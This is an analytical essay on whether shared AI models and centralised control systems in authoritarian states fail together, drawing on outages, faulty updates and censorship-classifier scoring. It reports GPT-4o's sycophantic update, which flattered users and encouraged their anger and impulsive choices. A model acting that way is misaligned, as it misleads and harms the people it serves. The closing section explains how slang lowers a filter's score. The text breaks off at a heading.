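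The overlap among Chinese models might be unusually high, partly because their developers can all draw on the same public Chinese-language web, which would leave the same gaps in their training data. The rare kind of protest discussed earlier has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 10,000 police reports. If three developers train on the same sample, all three models have that gap 37% of the time. If each developer collects its own sample, the chance that all three samples lack it is 0.37³, or about 5%. Collecting separate samples is the simplest remedy that Cohen and colleagues analyse, but it needs three times as much data and doesn't help with a kind of protest that every police force leaves out of its reports.

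Distillation, training one model to imitate another's answers, could have a similar effect even when the two models have different weights. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) concluded that most of the models it examined showed a high degree of distillation, with Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao among the exceptions. Models trained on the same text can also give similar answers, so similarity alone doesn't prove that one imitated the other. For a police force, the cause hardly matters, because either could make both models fail together. Doubao might make a better second model than most if the finding still holds for newer versions, which is far from certain.

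Whether distillation passes on particular errors is less clear. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) tested six models that started from Qwen or Meta's Llama and were then trained to imitate R1. All six did worse than before on questions about discrimination, and four did worse on the safety test as a whole. R1 could have passed on its own weaknesses, but extra training on a narrow set of material can also weaken a model's earlier safety training, whichever model produced that material. Telling these explanations apart would require checking whether the six models now fail on the same questions as R1.

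Chinese developers also have to satisfy the same censorship rules. The state wouldn't consider it an error if every model refused to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen protests, but it might if the police asked a model to summarise a post about the protests and it refused, or replied as R1 did to the question about the reef. Models from different developers might then give no usable answer on the same topics, including when those topics matter to the police. Police forces could train their own copies to answer, since the guidelines let departments train specialised models.

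Giving models the same test before release could also make their errors more alike. Knight and Leveson gave every student's program a different set of 200 tests, because a single set would have filtered out the same faults from all of them. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing makes each version more reliable but can make the versions less diverse. Developers who train for nearly the same political test will fix nearly the same faults, and they have less reason to look for faults the test doesn't cover, such as any involving Lin's slang phrase, which is too new to be on any such test.

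### What a mixture of models is worth

A mixture of models therefore falls somewhere between independent offices and identical copies. The table gives rough estimates of how often four offices would all miss the same threat if each misses 5% of real threats, as before. It covers the levels of correlation found in the experiments and the two extremes. The estimates extend Eckhardt and Lee's formula to four offices and assume that the difficulty of cases follows a beta distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1.

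| Correlation between errors | Where it comes from | Threats that all four offices miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent errors | 1 in 160,000 |
| 0.24 | Different models judging answers, in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | About 1 in 340 |
| 0.39 | Nine models comparing sentences, in Kohli's study | About 1 in 120 |
| 0.59 | Small models estimating quantities, in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | About 1 in 50 |
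| 1 | Copies of one model given the same information | 1 in 20 |

Far fewer threats would therefore get past all four offices if each used a different model than if they all used the same one. With a correlation of 0.39, the number falls by about five sixths, but it would still be more than a thousand times as high as if the offices failed independently. The argument's second premise, that using different models would not fully separate their failures, is well supported, but the stronger claim that different models are no better than one is not.

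These numbers are only a rough guide. None of the correlations comes from police data, and the models in Kohli's study were wrong about a third of the time, much more often than the 5% assumed here. The calculation also averages over easy and hard cases. Each model could be far more than 5% likely to miss a new kind of protest, and then all four offices could easily miss it even if the models erred independently.

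A regime could also run several models on every case and act whenever any of them raises an alarm. With three models and a correlation of 0.39, all three would miss about 1.2% of threats, compared with 5% for one model. But the extra models would also add false alarms. In Anastasopoulos and Lian's example, one system scanning a million people produced about 10,000 false alarms, so three such systems could produce up to 30,000. Only ten of the million people were real threats, so if one model misses 5% of them, the two extra models would find about 0.4 more on average.

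## Outages: what happened when centralized control systems stopped

The argument's third premise is that a shared failure would disable real coercive capacity. No known outage tests this directly, because none has involved one AI model running a regime's whole coercive apparatus. The systems that have stopped include health apps, internet filters, a chatbot and a government data centre, and most contained little or no AI. But these outages can help answer the narrower question of whether people gain any freedom when a centralised system that controls them stops working.

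The effect of an outage depends partly on the control system's default. A system fails closed if it blocks everything when it stops, and it fails open if it lets everything through. Suppose the moderation model had been down when the shopkeeper Lin posted about her demolished shop. A platform that publishes only what the model approves would have held her post along with everyone else's, including harmless ones about recipes and football scores, while a platform that publishes whatever the model hasn't blocked would have shown them all.

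### Health codes in three Chinese cities

During the Covid-19 pandemic, people in Chinese cities had to show a code on their phones to board a bus or enter a shop. The codes were a public health measure, but they also let officials restrict individuals' movement. In 2022 officials in Zhengzhou turned bank depositors' codes red to keep them from protesting.

On the evening of 19 December 2021 Xi'an, a city of 12 million, ordered residents to show a negative test from the past 48 hours to enter public places, including their workplaces. Tens of thousands queued for tests that night. Sixth Tone's *Xi’an Residents Report Health App Crashes Amid Virus Surge* (2021) reported that so many people looked up their results the next morning that the app crashed, along with the health code. People couldn't take public transport or go to work. Subway staff started photographing commuters' identity cards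 instead of checking their codes, and one resident described waiting hours to get into a station. The photographs recorded who had entered but presumably couldn't show who had tested negative.

Sixth Tone reported that the app was working again by the end of the day, while *Behind the Collapse of Xi'an Covid-19 App* (Sun, 2022) said the repair took about 24 hours. Engineers then raised the system's capacity to 40,000 queries per second, but it crashed again on 4 January 2022 for about two hours. The city blamed a surge in users to ten times the number before the outbreak. An expert Sun interviewed said that the congestion made a security firewall discard data, but that the underlying problem was a design that couldn't handle so many people at once.

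Some arithmetic supports the expert. If each look-up took one query, 40,000 queries per second could serve all 12 million residents in five minutes. For the app to crash at that capacity, people must have been reloading it repeatedly, each look-up must have triggered many queries, or another part of the system must have been the bottleneck.

Nearly ten companies had supplied parts of the project, and they disagreed about whose part had failed. A source told Sun that Alibaba Cloud had made a network error and that slow database queries had added to the congestion, which Alibaba denied. Having many suppliers didn't protect the city, because the app needed all the parts to work at once. If ten parts each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all ten work at once only about 99% of the time.

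After the first crash, the head of the city's data bureau, Liu Jun, advised residents not to open the code unless they had to. People online replied that they only opened it when they had to. The day after the second crash, the city's Communist Party committee suspended him and ordered him to write a self-criticism. Caixin's *Xi’an Data Chief Suspended Over Covid-19 Tracing App Crashes* (2022) noted that the crashes had kept people from checking in to venues. Some residents complained that they couldn't even leave home to get tested, so the failure tightened control but hindered the government's goal of finding infections.

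Beijing's health code failed at around 10 a.m. on 26 January 2022, during mass testing in some districts. According to Global Times' *Beijing health code briefly crashes as city launches mass testing* (2022), the versions on WeChat and the city's own app recovered after about an hour, but the version on the payment app Alipay was apparently still failing when the article appeared. Having three ways to reach the code didn't give residents a reliable backup. The article described a technical fault but didn't give its cause.

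The Beijing app also kept responding during the fault, but with a message that it had found no record of a test. A guard at a door could not have used it to tell a resident who had tested negative that morning from one who had never tested. Some residents said the fault had kept them from taking a test. There was no sign that the city relaxed its rules, perhaps because the main fault ended so quickly.

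In Chengdu, officials relaxed the rules. The city had ordered residents to stay at home from the evening of 1 September 2022, but each household could send one person out for two hours a day to buy supplies if that person had a negative Covid test from the past 24 hours. On 2 September the city introduced a new testing system, which crashed that evening. Huang (2022) reported in *Issues resolved after crash of testing system* that people queued in the rain until officials sent them home untested.

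Nobody could get a new test result, and everyone's old one was about to expire. Chengdu apologised the next day and began accepting tests up to 48 hours old. The education bureau, which had required five consecutive days of testing before the start of term, said that pupils could enrol without a result from 2 September. These changes only made up for the tests the city had failed to carry out. The order to stay at home remained in force, and the city scheduled three more days of mass testing.

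### The Great Firewall's 74 minutes

The Great Firewall blocks many foreign websites by interrupting connections to them. If it detects a banned site, it can send forged messages that make the computers at both ends close the connection.

From about 00:34 to 01:48 Beijing time on 20 August 2025, China's Great Firewall blocked every connection on port 443, the channel that most encrypted websites use. In *Analysis of the GFW's Unconditional Port 443 Block on August 20, 2025*, Wu tested connections between a server in Beijing and several computers abroad. Other common channels still worked, including the one for unencrypted web pages. The block worked in both directions, so people abroad couldn't reach Chinese sites on that port either.

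The cause is unknown. Wu compared the forged messages with those sent by known firewall equipment. The closest match sends three identical messages, but in this incident two values in each message went up by one from the first to the third. Wu concluded that the equipment was either new or in an unfamiliar state, possibly because it was misconfigured. A deliberate test would also fit the evidence, and might well be scheduled for the middle of the night.

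People in China briefly lost access even to foreign sites that the government permits, and nobody gained access to a banned one. If this was a mistake, the firewall failed closed. Officials don't appear to have explained the outage.

### Russia's overloaded filters

Russia provides the best evidence that a technical failure can loosen control. Every Russian internet provider must install inspection equipment that only Roskomnadzor, the state censorship agency, controls. According to Mediazona's *Russia’s internet censorship in 2026* (2026), a telecoms source told the newspaper Kommersant in March that the equipment couldn't always handle all the traffic, so blocked sites occasionally opened.

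Re: Russia's *The Second War with Telegram*, citing sources who spoke to Forbes Russia, explains that when the filters have too much to check, they switch unpredictably into a bypass mode and let traffic through. This has restored access to WhatsApp and other services. Part of the load reportedly comes from a tool built into Telegram that generates meaningless traffic, so users trying to get around the filters may have helped overload them.

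www1.ru's *Expert Klimenko* (2026) reports that Roskomnadzor denies lacking capacity. The government plans to increase filtering capacity from 382 terabits per second in 2025 to 954 by 2030, for about $186 million. This plan is consistent with the reports of overload, but a government with adequate filters would probably plan an expansion too, because internet traffic keeps growing.

These lapses let people reach banned services but did not make them much freer. Nobody could predict when WhatsApp would return, so it would have been a poor way to organise anything. In surveys by the Levada Centre, a Russian pollster, 36% of respondents already used VPNs, which disguise traffic to get past the filters. Many of the people who most wanted the blocked services already had a way to reach them.

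The same equipment may have failed closed on 3 April 2026, when apps and card payments stopped working at several of Russia's largest banks. Reports of faults peaked for about two hours, according to The Moscow Times' *Mass outage hits Sberbank and other major Russian lenders* (2026). Moscow metro turnstiles stopped accepting bank cards, and staff let passengers in free to prevent crowding.

There are several explanations for the bank outage. In a Forbes Russia article that was later deleted, but which www1.ru (2026) summarised, two industry sources suggested that the filters had collapsed under the accumulated number of blocking rules. One admitted to having only indirect evidence. Another theory was that Roskomnadzor had blocked internet addresses that the banks themselves used. The operator of Russia's payment system blamed a technical failure at one bank. That is plausible too. The Record's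 *Major outage hits Russian banking apps, metro payments across regions* explained that Sberbank processes card payments for so many shops that a fault there could affect customers of other banks.

If the filters were responsible, the same equipment can fail in two ways. It can let traffic through unchecked when it detects that it is overloaded, or block traffic when it freezes. Russian providers also have a reason to keep a broken filter in place. Mediazona found that courts in Moscow and St Petersburg had started to fine providers whose traffic bypassed the equipment.

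If the filters stop working, the state can also shut down the internet. Mobile internet in central Moscow was off for nearly three weeks in March 2026, reportedly on the orders of the FSB. During such shutdowns the authorities can keep approved sites running. Shutdowns do heavy economic damage, since shops can't take cards and people can't call taxis, and they anger many people who have no interest in politics. But a regime facing a protest might accept a few days of this, so it might still be able to censor without its filters.

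### DeepSeek's chatbot and the copies on police servers

On 30 March 2026, DeepSeek's chatbot was down for 7 hours and 13 minutes, until 10:33 in the morning, its longest outage since the company became famous in early 2025, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek AI chatbot suffers longest outage since viral rise* (2026). According to Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Outage Lasts Over Seven Hours, Raises Reliability Questions*, DeepSeek had reported a fault the evening before and marked it resolved about two hours later, but the problem returned. The company gave no cause.

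The outage of DeepSeek's chatbot didn't necessarily affect police stations that used the company's models. The chatbot runs on DeepSeek's computers, but a police force that has downloaded the weights runs the model on its own server, which can answer questions without contacting DeepSeek. The outage would have affected a station if it sent its questions to DeepSeek's computers, or if the cause was faulty software that the station had also installed.

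Even DeepSeek's own services can fail separately. Its API, which lets other companies' software use the models, had day-long outages in late January 2025, but the chatbot's website had no major outage longer than two hours until March 2026.

OpenAI had an outage of similar length on 23 July 2026 and did publish the cause. Some users had trouble with ChatGPT and other services for nearly seven hours because failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider disrupted traffic to and from one region. The services started to recover after three and a half hours, but then the provider's automatic protection against cyberattacks disrupted the network again. The models weren't at fault, and a copy of the same weights in another building would have kept working.

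Local copies protect a ministry from outages like these, but offices that share a provincial platform would still depend on the province's data centre.

### South Korea's data centre fire

The longest outage among these cases happened in a democracy. On the evening of 26 September 2025, workers were moving batteries at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, when one caught fire. The fire took almost 22 hours to put out. It knocked 647 government systems offline, including 436 that served the public and 211 internal networks, according to The Korea Times (2025).

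The fire destroyed the room that held 96 of the 647 systems. The other 551 were not directly damaged but stopped because they were in the same building. The Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems* described plans to restart them in sequence.

The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reported that only 28 of the 647 systems (4.3%) had standby servers that could take over immediately, and that none of the 96 destroyed systems did. Another 19 systems had live copies of their data but no server ready to use them. The fire also destroyed a shared drive where about 191,000 civil servants kept their work documents. The drive had no external backup because of its size.

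Recovery took 95 days. On 8 October, the thirteenth day of the outage, only 167 systems were working again. The interior minister explained that engineers couldn't restore systems one by one because many on the damaged floor worked together with others on the floor below (The Asia Business Daily, *Government Network Restoration Rate at 25.8%... 167 Systems Recovered*, 2025). All 40 top-priority systems were back by 31 October, five weeks after the fire, the newspaper reported. The last systems returned on 29 December, and the government announced the next day that recovery was complete (The Asia Business Daily, *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*).

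The government kept working, though less conveniently. Officials lost their email and turned to private messaging apps. Foreign visitors couldn't enter their Korean address in the online arrival form, so immigration officers checked the addresses and typed them in by hand (Korean Ministry of Justice, *Korea’s E-Arrival Card System Fully Operational*, 2025). Visitors had no more freedom to enter the country than before. President Lee Jae Myung apologised for the inconvenience, and parliament approved 343.4 billion won to improve recovery systems and gradually move the ageing centre.

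The Daejeon fire matters here mainly because the outage it caused lasted so long. The failures in Xi'an, Beijing and Chengdu ended within hours or had a workaround by the next day. After a fire, engineers have to replace equipment and reconnect systems that depend on each other, which can take weeks. Xi'an's app ran on a shared government cloud, and the 2025 guidelines encourage provinces to put their AI on shared platforms too. If a province had prepared as badly as Daejeon, a similar fire at one of these platforms could stop several offices for long enough to matter politically.

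### Gates and detectors

In October 2026, dispatch software at the police communications centre in Oakland, California, froze and displayed an error message. Dispatchers also lost their phone lines and internet connection, according to Police1's *Calif. dispatch center forced to reroute calls amid technical issues* (2026). *Calif. Police Department Restricts Responses After 911, Dispatch Systems Go Down* (2026) reported that the police restricted which incidents they responded to and temporarily moved emergency calls to the county sheriff's office.

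In this case the failure reduced what the police could do, which is consistent with the third premise. The effect was limited partly because a neighbouring force had a working emergency line. A Chinese county that relied on its province's platform might not have that backup, because its neighbours could lose the same system. The table's second column describes what happened by default, and the third describes any loosening of control.

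| What failed | Immediate effect | Did control loosen? |
|---|---|---|
| Xi'an's health code | Residents couldn't enter stations or workplaces | Slightly, when subway staff photographed identity cards instead |
| Beijing's health code | Test results disappeared from the app | Apparently not |
| Chengdu's testing system | Residents couldn't renew their permission to go out | Slightly, when the city accepted older tests |
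| The Great Firewall | Encrypted connections abroad failed | No |
| Russia's overloaded filters | Blocked sites reopened | Yes, without anyone deciding it |
| Russian bank payments | Metro turnstiles rejected bank cards | Only for fares, when staff let passengers in free |
| South Korea's data centre | Hundreds of government services stopped | Not at the border, where officers took over by hand |
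| Oakland's police dispatch | Police restricted their responses | Yes, to some extent |

Six of the eight failures at first blocked people or deprived them of a service. In three of those six, officials or staff then relaxed a rule because enforcing it had become impractical, not because they wanted to give people more freedom.

Most of the systems in these outages were gates, which people had to get through to do something. Much of the AI in policing consists of detectors, such as a camera alarm for crowds or a model that looks for hidden risks in complaints, and people can act whether or not a detector is working. If the camera alarm had been off on Friday, Lin and her eleven neighbours could have gathered outside the district office as usual, and the only difference would have been that the duty officer got no alert. These outages therefore don't show that an AI failure would usually tighten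 control.

When a detector stops, people it would have flagged get through unless officers compensate. Officers could send patrols to likely places or close a square to everybody, which would restrict more people than the detector did. They would soon notice an outage, but there might not be enough officers to do either.

South Korea's fire also shut down a detection system, the national database for reporting infectious diseases, for a month. The disease control agency took urgent reports by phone and, within a day, set up online forms for most others. For the main diseases the agency later compared, the forms had captured 3,913 cases, about 95% of the 4,098 in the restored database. So officials can quickly replace even a national detection system with simple tools, but these officials had help from doctors and health centres that wanted to report. People planning a protest won't report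 their plans to the police, and a police force that has dismissed its informants couldn't get them back in a day.

A censorship outage can either block posts or let them through unchecked. Suppose a platform receives 10 million posts a day, and its model settles 99% of them, leaving 100,000 for human reviewers. If the model stops, the reviewers can still read only 100,000, and the platform has to hold or publish the other 9.9 million. Chinese platforms are legally responsible for what users post, so they would probably hold most posts at first, or fall back on an old list of banned words. They would lose users and advertising if they held everything for long. An outage across the whole apparatus could therefore leave posts stuck in a queue while crowds gathered unnoticed.

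### The outages nobody hears about

These cases overrepresent failures that the public could see. When a health code fails closed, millions of people are stuck outside shops and stations, and many of them complain online. The only people who know that a police detector has failed open may be the officers who use it, and they have good reasons to keep quiet. There seems to be no public account of a Chinese police or surveillance platform going down in 2026, but such platforms may have been very reliable or may have failed several times in secret.

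This bias could produce most of the pattern in the table. Suppose twenty control systems fail, ten of them closed and ten open. If the public hears about 90% of the closed failures and 10% of the open ones, it will know of nine closed failures and one open failure. The known cases are therefore good evidence that control systems often fail closed, but they don't reliably show how often such systems fail open.

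Even a failure that affects millions can be hard to document. Wu could measure the Great Firewall's block only because users reported it quickly. The block had ended by the time a full scan of the channels was ready at 01:48. The data from the 74-minute block is too limited to identify the equipment involved, and a similar fault lasting ten minutes might have left only a few complaints about slow internet.

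Governments can also remove reports after they appear. Roskomnadzor ordered Russian outlets to delete articles linking the 3 April bank outage to its own blocking, according to Meduza's *Russia’s internet regulator orders outlets to delete reports linking bank disruptions* (2026). In its notice, the agency called the articles an attempt to destabilise the political situation. Natalia Kasperskaya, a Kremlin supporter and co-founder of the security company Kaspersky, had accused the agency of knocking out half of the Russian internet's services. Meduza's *Russia’s internet regulator blames Rostelecom network fault for widespread outages* (2026) reported that she had to apologise. After another large outage on 6 April, Roskomnadzor blamed the telecom company Rostelecom.

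The deletions don't prove that the filters caused the bank outage, because an agency that knew the rumour was false would also have wanted it gone. But they make the cause much harder for outsiders to establish, since the deleted reports favoured one explanation and the remaining official statements favoured another. There was a similar dispute in August 2024, when Telegram and WhatsApp briefly stopped working in Russia. Roskomnadzor blamed a cyberattack, while internet experts suspected that the authorities had tried to block the apps, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia blames Telegram, WhatsApp outage on cyberattack as experts point to censorship* (2024). The difference matters because a botched block would be a fault in the state's own controls.

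Secrecy can also keep rulers from learning about failures. Xi'an suspended its data chief after two crashes that the whole city had noticed. An official whose system fails without the public noticing could reasonably conclude that it is safer to repair it and tell no one, not even superiors. A ministry that relied on such officials would underestimate how often its systems fail and might spend too little on spares.

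Some outages are hard for a government to measure even when it wants to. South Korea said for almost two weeks that the Daejeon fire had stopped 647 systems, but the correct number was 709. Officials could make an accurate count only after they restored the centre's own management system, which had also stopped, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*.

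## Faulty updates that reach every office at once

A fire like the one in Daejeon stops the systems in one building. A faulty update can break machines in separate buildings, with separate power supplies and networks, because the developer sends the same change to all of them. Some bad updates stop a system immediately. Others leave it running but make its answers worse, which can go unnoticed for weeks.

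### How a change reaches an office

The slowest way to change a model is to replace its weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company did this for GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Engineers fine-tuned a base model on good example answers, then scored its further answers and adjusted the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. They tried the result on test questions, had specialists chat with it, and gave it to a small number of users before releasing it to everyone. GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year. A police force that runs a downloaded model has to download and install the new file, which can be hundreds of gigabytes.

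Changing the model's instructions is much quicker. Most applications put the same text, called a system prompt, before every question to tell the model how to behave. An engineer who edits one sentence of it can affect every answer within minutes, without changing the weights.

Lists of banned terms and other rules outside the model also spread quickly, as do thresholds, such as the score of 0.9 above which the platform in Lin's case blocks a post. These files are small, and censors have to change them often because people keep inventing new slang.

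The last route is the serving software, which distributes requests among servers, runs the calculation on the chips and picks each word from the model's probabilities. A fault in this software can make the answers wrong even when the model itself is good.

### Seventy-eight minutes in July 2024

CrowdStrike is an American security company whose software monitors its customers' computers for signs of intrusion. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 it sent those computers a new file of detection rules, which it withdrew at 05:27. In between, more than eight million Windows machines crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, and Microsoft put the number at 8.5 million.

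CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a counting error. Each rule of this type had 21 fields to compare with what was happening on the computer, but the program on the computer supplied only 20 values. This did no harm while the rules accepted any value in the 21st field, as they all did in the tests and the first four releases. One of the rules sent on 19 July required a specific value in that field. When the program tried to read a 21st value, it read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's checking tool had approved the file because it was also written as if the program supplied 21 values.

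The flaw had been on customers' machines for 142 days, since 28 February. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company released its main software in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but sent rule files to everyone at once. Running an older version therefore protected a customer only if that version predated the flaw. Mac and Linux machines were unaffected, as were Windows machines that were offline for those 78 minutes. A police force that tests every new model for a month but accepts new lists of banned terms every day would be similarly exposed.

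The fault was obvious without a sensitive test, so the bad file was live only briefly, but repairing the damage took much longer. CrowdStrike's software loads early when Windows starts, so many machines crashed again before they could download the corrected file, and technicians had to fix them by hand. About 99% were back online by 29 July. A regime with computers in thousands of police stations could face the same manual repairs, but if the stations only send questions to a provincial platform, engineers would mainly have to repair the platform.

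### Updates that leave the model running

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging their anger and impulsive decisions. By Sunday, user feedback and the company's monitoring had made the problem clear. Engineers changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

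None of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, and the users who tried the new version early seemed to like it. Some of the specialists felt that it was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the quantitative results. The company suspects that one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A police model trained on officers' ratings could go wrong in the same way, since an officer may well approve of a report that confirms his suspicions and would then have little reason to complain about the update.

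Three days is quick for this kind of fault. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had two longer runs of quality problems, one in 2025 and one in 2026. Neither involved a change to the weights. The 2025 dates come from McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) and the 2026 dates from Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| What changed | What went wrong | How long it lasted |
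|---|---|---|
| Routing of requests, 2025 | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 30 days |
| Server settings, 2025 | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers | 8 days |
| Word-picking software, 2025 | The model sometimes lost its most probable next word | 10 to 18 days, depending on the model |
| Default reasoning effort, 2026 | The model thought less before answering | 34 days |
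| Handling of old sessions, 2026 | The model kept forgetting its earlier reasoning | 15 days |
| System prompt, 2026 | A limit on the length of answers made its code worse | 4 days |

The routing fault at first affected only about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, one of the Claude models. On 29 August 2025 a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load made it much worse, and in the worst hour two days later it affected 16% of requests. Complaints had increased by then, but they described different symptoms because three faults overlapped, and engineers didn't immediately connect them with the change. The company's own evaluations had missed the problem. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, credits detailed user reports with helping to find the first two faults it fixed.

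The 2026 faults affected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic chose and announced the lower reasoning effort, then reversed the decision after users objected. The forgetting was a bug. Engineers meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour, but the software cleared it again at every later turn. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took over a week.

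When Anthropic later gave the faulty code to two of its models for review, Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 didn't. Better AI reviewers may stop more of these faults before release, which would weaken this part of the case for correlated failure. They would help less with a fault like the length limit, a single plain-language instruction that passed several weeks of testing before a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop on one of them.

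The routing fault is also good evidence that separate hosting limits how far a fault spreads. Amazon and Google sell access to the same Claude models through their own clouds. At its peak the fault affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service, about a ninetieth of the 16% figure, and fewer than one request in 250,000 on Google's. But running models on different systems creates more places for faults to start. Anthropic uses three kinds of chips, and an engineer at Google DeepMind, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), wondered whether the flexibility was worth the trouble. Chinese provinces that each host their own copy of DeepSeek would face the same trade-off.

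### Staged release and rollback

The standard protection against a bad update is to release it in stages.

1. Engineers run the new version on test cases with known answers.
2. They install it in a few offices, called canaries after the birds that miners used to detect gas.
3. They wait, and compare crashes, alerts and complaints in those offices with the figures from before.
4. If nothing looks wrong, they install it in a larger group and wait again, until every office has it.
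5. If something does look wrong, they stop and switch the affected offices back to the old version, which is called rollback.

CrowdStrike adopted a similar procedure for its rule files after the July 2024 crash. If it had sent the faulty update to 1% of machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

Rare errors are much harder to catch with a staged release. Suppose a ministry first installs an update in 30 of its 3,000 offices, and each office handles 200 cases a day. An update that spoils one case in 10,000 will affect 0.6 cases a day in those 30 offices. If someone reports one in twenty of these, the ministry will get about one report a month. A ministry that waited a week between stages could easily finish the whole release before the first report arrived. The update would then be spoiling 60 cases a day across all 3,000 offices.

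More common errors can also be hard to see, because the old version makes mistakes too. If an update raises the error rate from 5% to 6%, the ministry would need to test each version on a separate set of about 8,000 cases with known answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. It would do better to run both versions on the same cases and have officers read only those on which they disagree. Suppose the new version gets 2% of cases wrong that the old one got right, and corrects 1% that the old one got wrong. About 2,300 cases would then be enough, and officers would have to read only about 70 of them.

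So a competent ministry could catch many bad updates with little effort, provided its sample included the kind of case that the update had damaged. For the rest, it would depend on people reporting errors, as Anthropic did. Programmers can see when their code doesn't work, and they are paying customers who want it fixed. Lin can't know that a new version of the hotline's model has given her complaint a lower priority. Officers will notice extra false positives because they make pointless visits, but they seldom learn of a false negative, and the person the model missed won't tell them. A ministry would therefore tend to hear sooner about an update that made its model flag too many people than about one that made it flag too few. If it fixed only the faults it heard about, those that caused false negatives would accumulate.

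Secrecy also slows diagnosis. According to Anthropic's postmortem (quoted at length in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic*), the 2025 faults were harder to investigate because the company's privacy rules limit when engineers can look at users' conversations, particularly ones that nobody has reported. Police can read their own records freely, but the developer's engineers, who understand the model best, may not be allowed to see case files. A province embarrassed by a failure may also not warn its neighbours, in which case trying the update there first would not protect the others.

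Rollback has its own limits. On 12 November 2026 a fault in Microsoft's email and office services affected customers in 74 countries. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, attributes this to an update to the servers that direct traffic. The update had run worldwide without trouble for over three months, and Microsoft had tested it on weaker machines, where the bug was less severe. Then, while nearly 14% of the servers' capacity was out of service, traffic from the Teams chat program moved onto the rest. Microsoft (2026) later reported that this coincided with peak North American traffic and that the servers should still have coped, but they began to freeze. As each one stopped, its traffic moved to another with the same bug, and within two hours more than 80% were unresponsive.

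The normal rollback tools couldn't quickly undo a change that old, so engineers had to write a new update. Waiting longer between stages would have helped only if one of the early stages had included a similar surge. For a police platform, the first real surge might come during a wave of protests.

### Copies that don't update themselves

A copy of DeepSeek on a police server stays the same until somebody replaces it. If DeepSeek released a version as flawed as OpenAI's, the police would be unaffected unless they installed it, and they could wait to hear what other users thought. Different installation dates also limit the damage. If 31 provincial forces each install a new release on a random day over six months, a fault that appears after 30 days will have reached about five of them, and one that takes 142 days to appear, as CrowdStrike's did, will have reached about 24. These figures may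 be optimistic, because finding the fault could take longer with fewer early users.

An office that delays an update keeps the old flaws, although officers can make up for some of them, such as missing slang, with documents and word lists. Security holes in the software around the model are more urgent, because AI now finds them so quickly. Kitson (2026), in *AI speeds up the detection of software bugs*, reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier. Attackers had exploited more than 1,300 of the 100,000 vulnerabilities that researchers had publicly documented that year. An office that skipped a random fix would therefore usually come to no harm, but it can't always tell in advance which fixes matter.

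Rushing updates is also dangerous. In the same month, three big American banks and an internal communications system at the National Security Agency had outages. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked them to botched security fixes. Other officials said the incidents were unrelated. Both could be right, since organisations that rush different fixes for the same reason can break separate systems within days of each other. Chinese departments may face similar pressure, because the Cyberspace Administration of China wants them to update their models routinely.

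Delaying updates mainly protects an office from faults that other people notice quickly. The flaws behind the CrowdStrike and Microsoft outages had each been in use for more than three months before they did any harm, so an office that always waited three months before installing an update would still have installed both.

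## Blind spots shared by every copy of a censorship model

Careful updating can't protect a regime from a flaw that a model has had since training. In a censorship model, the most serious such flaw is a blind spot that makes it score some class of banned messages as harmless. Every website and app that runs the model then has the same blind spot, but censors may also be able to fix it everywhere at once, so a shared model isn't necessarily easier to evade than many separate ones.

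### From a post to a score

A censorship model first splits a post into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. It then recalculates these numbers many times, each time taking the surrounding tokens into account, so that "gathering" is treated differently next to "family" than next to "district office". Finally it combines everything into a single number, *z*, and converts that into a probability that the post breaks the rules:

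probability = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ), where *e* is about 2.718.

The shopkeeper Lin's post about her demolished shop scored 0.6, which corresponds to a *z* of about 0.4. The platform blocks anything above 0.9 and publishes anything below 0.3, so her post went to a human reviewer. Suppose she had called Friday's gathering by the slang phrase that the model takes to mean a sale, and this had lowered *z* by 3.4. The score would have dropped to about 0.05, and the platform would have published the post without anyone reading it.

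The software processes photographs in a similar way. It cuts each picture into small squares and turns each square into numbers. It may also read any writing in the picture and score that as text.

Copies with the same weights give a post the same score, apart from tiny rounding differences between chips. Platforms can choose different thresholds, but this mostly affects doubtful cases. A platform that published only posts scoring below 0.1 would send a post that scored 0.2 to a reviewer but would still publish Lin's post, which scored 0.05. A threshold low enough to stop her post would also hold back a huge number of harmless ones.

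### When each company kept its own list

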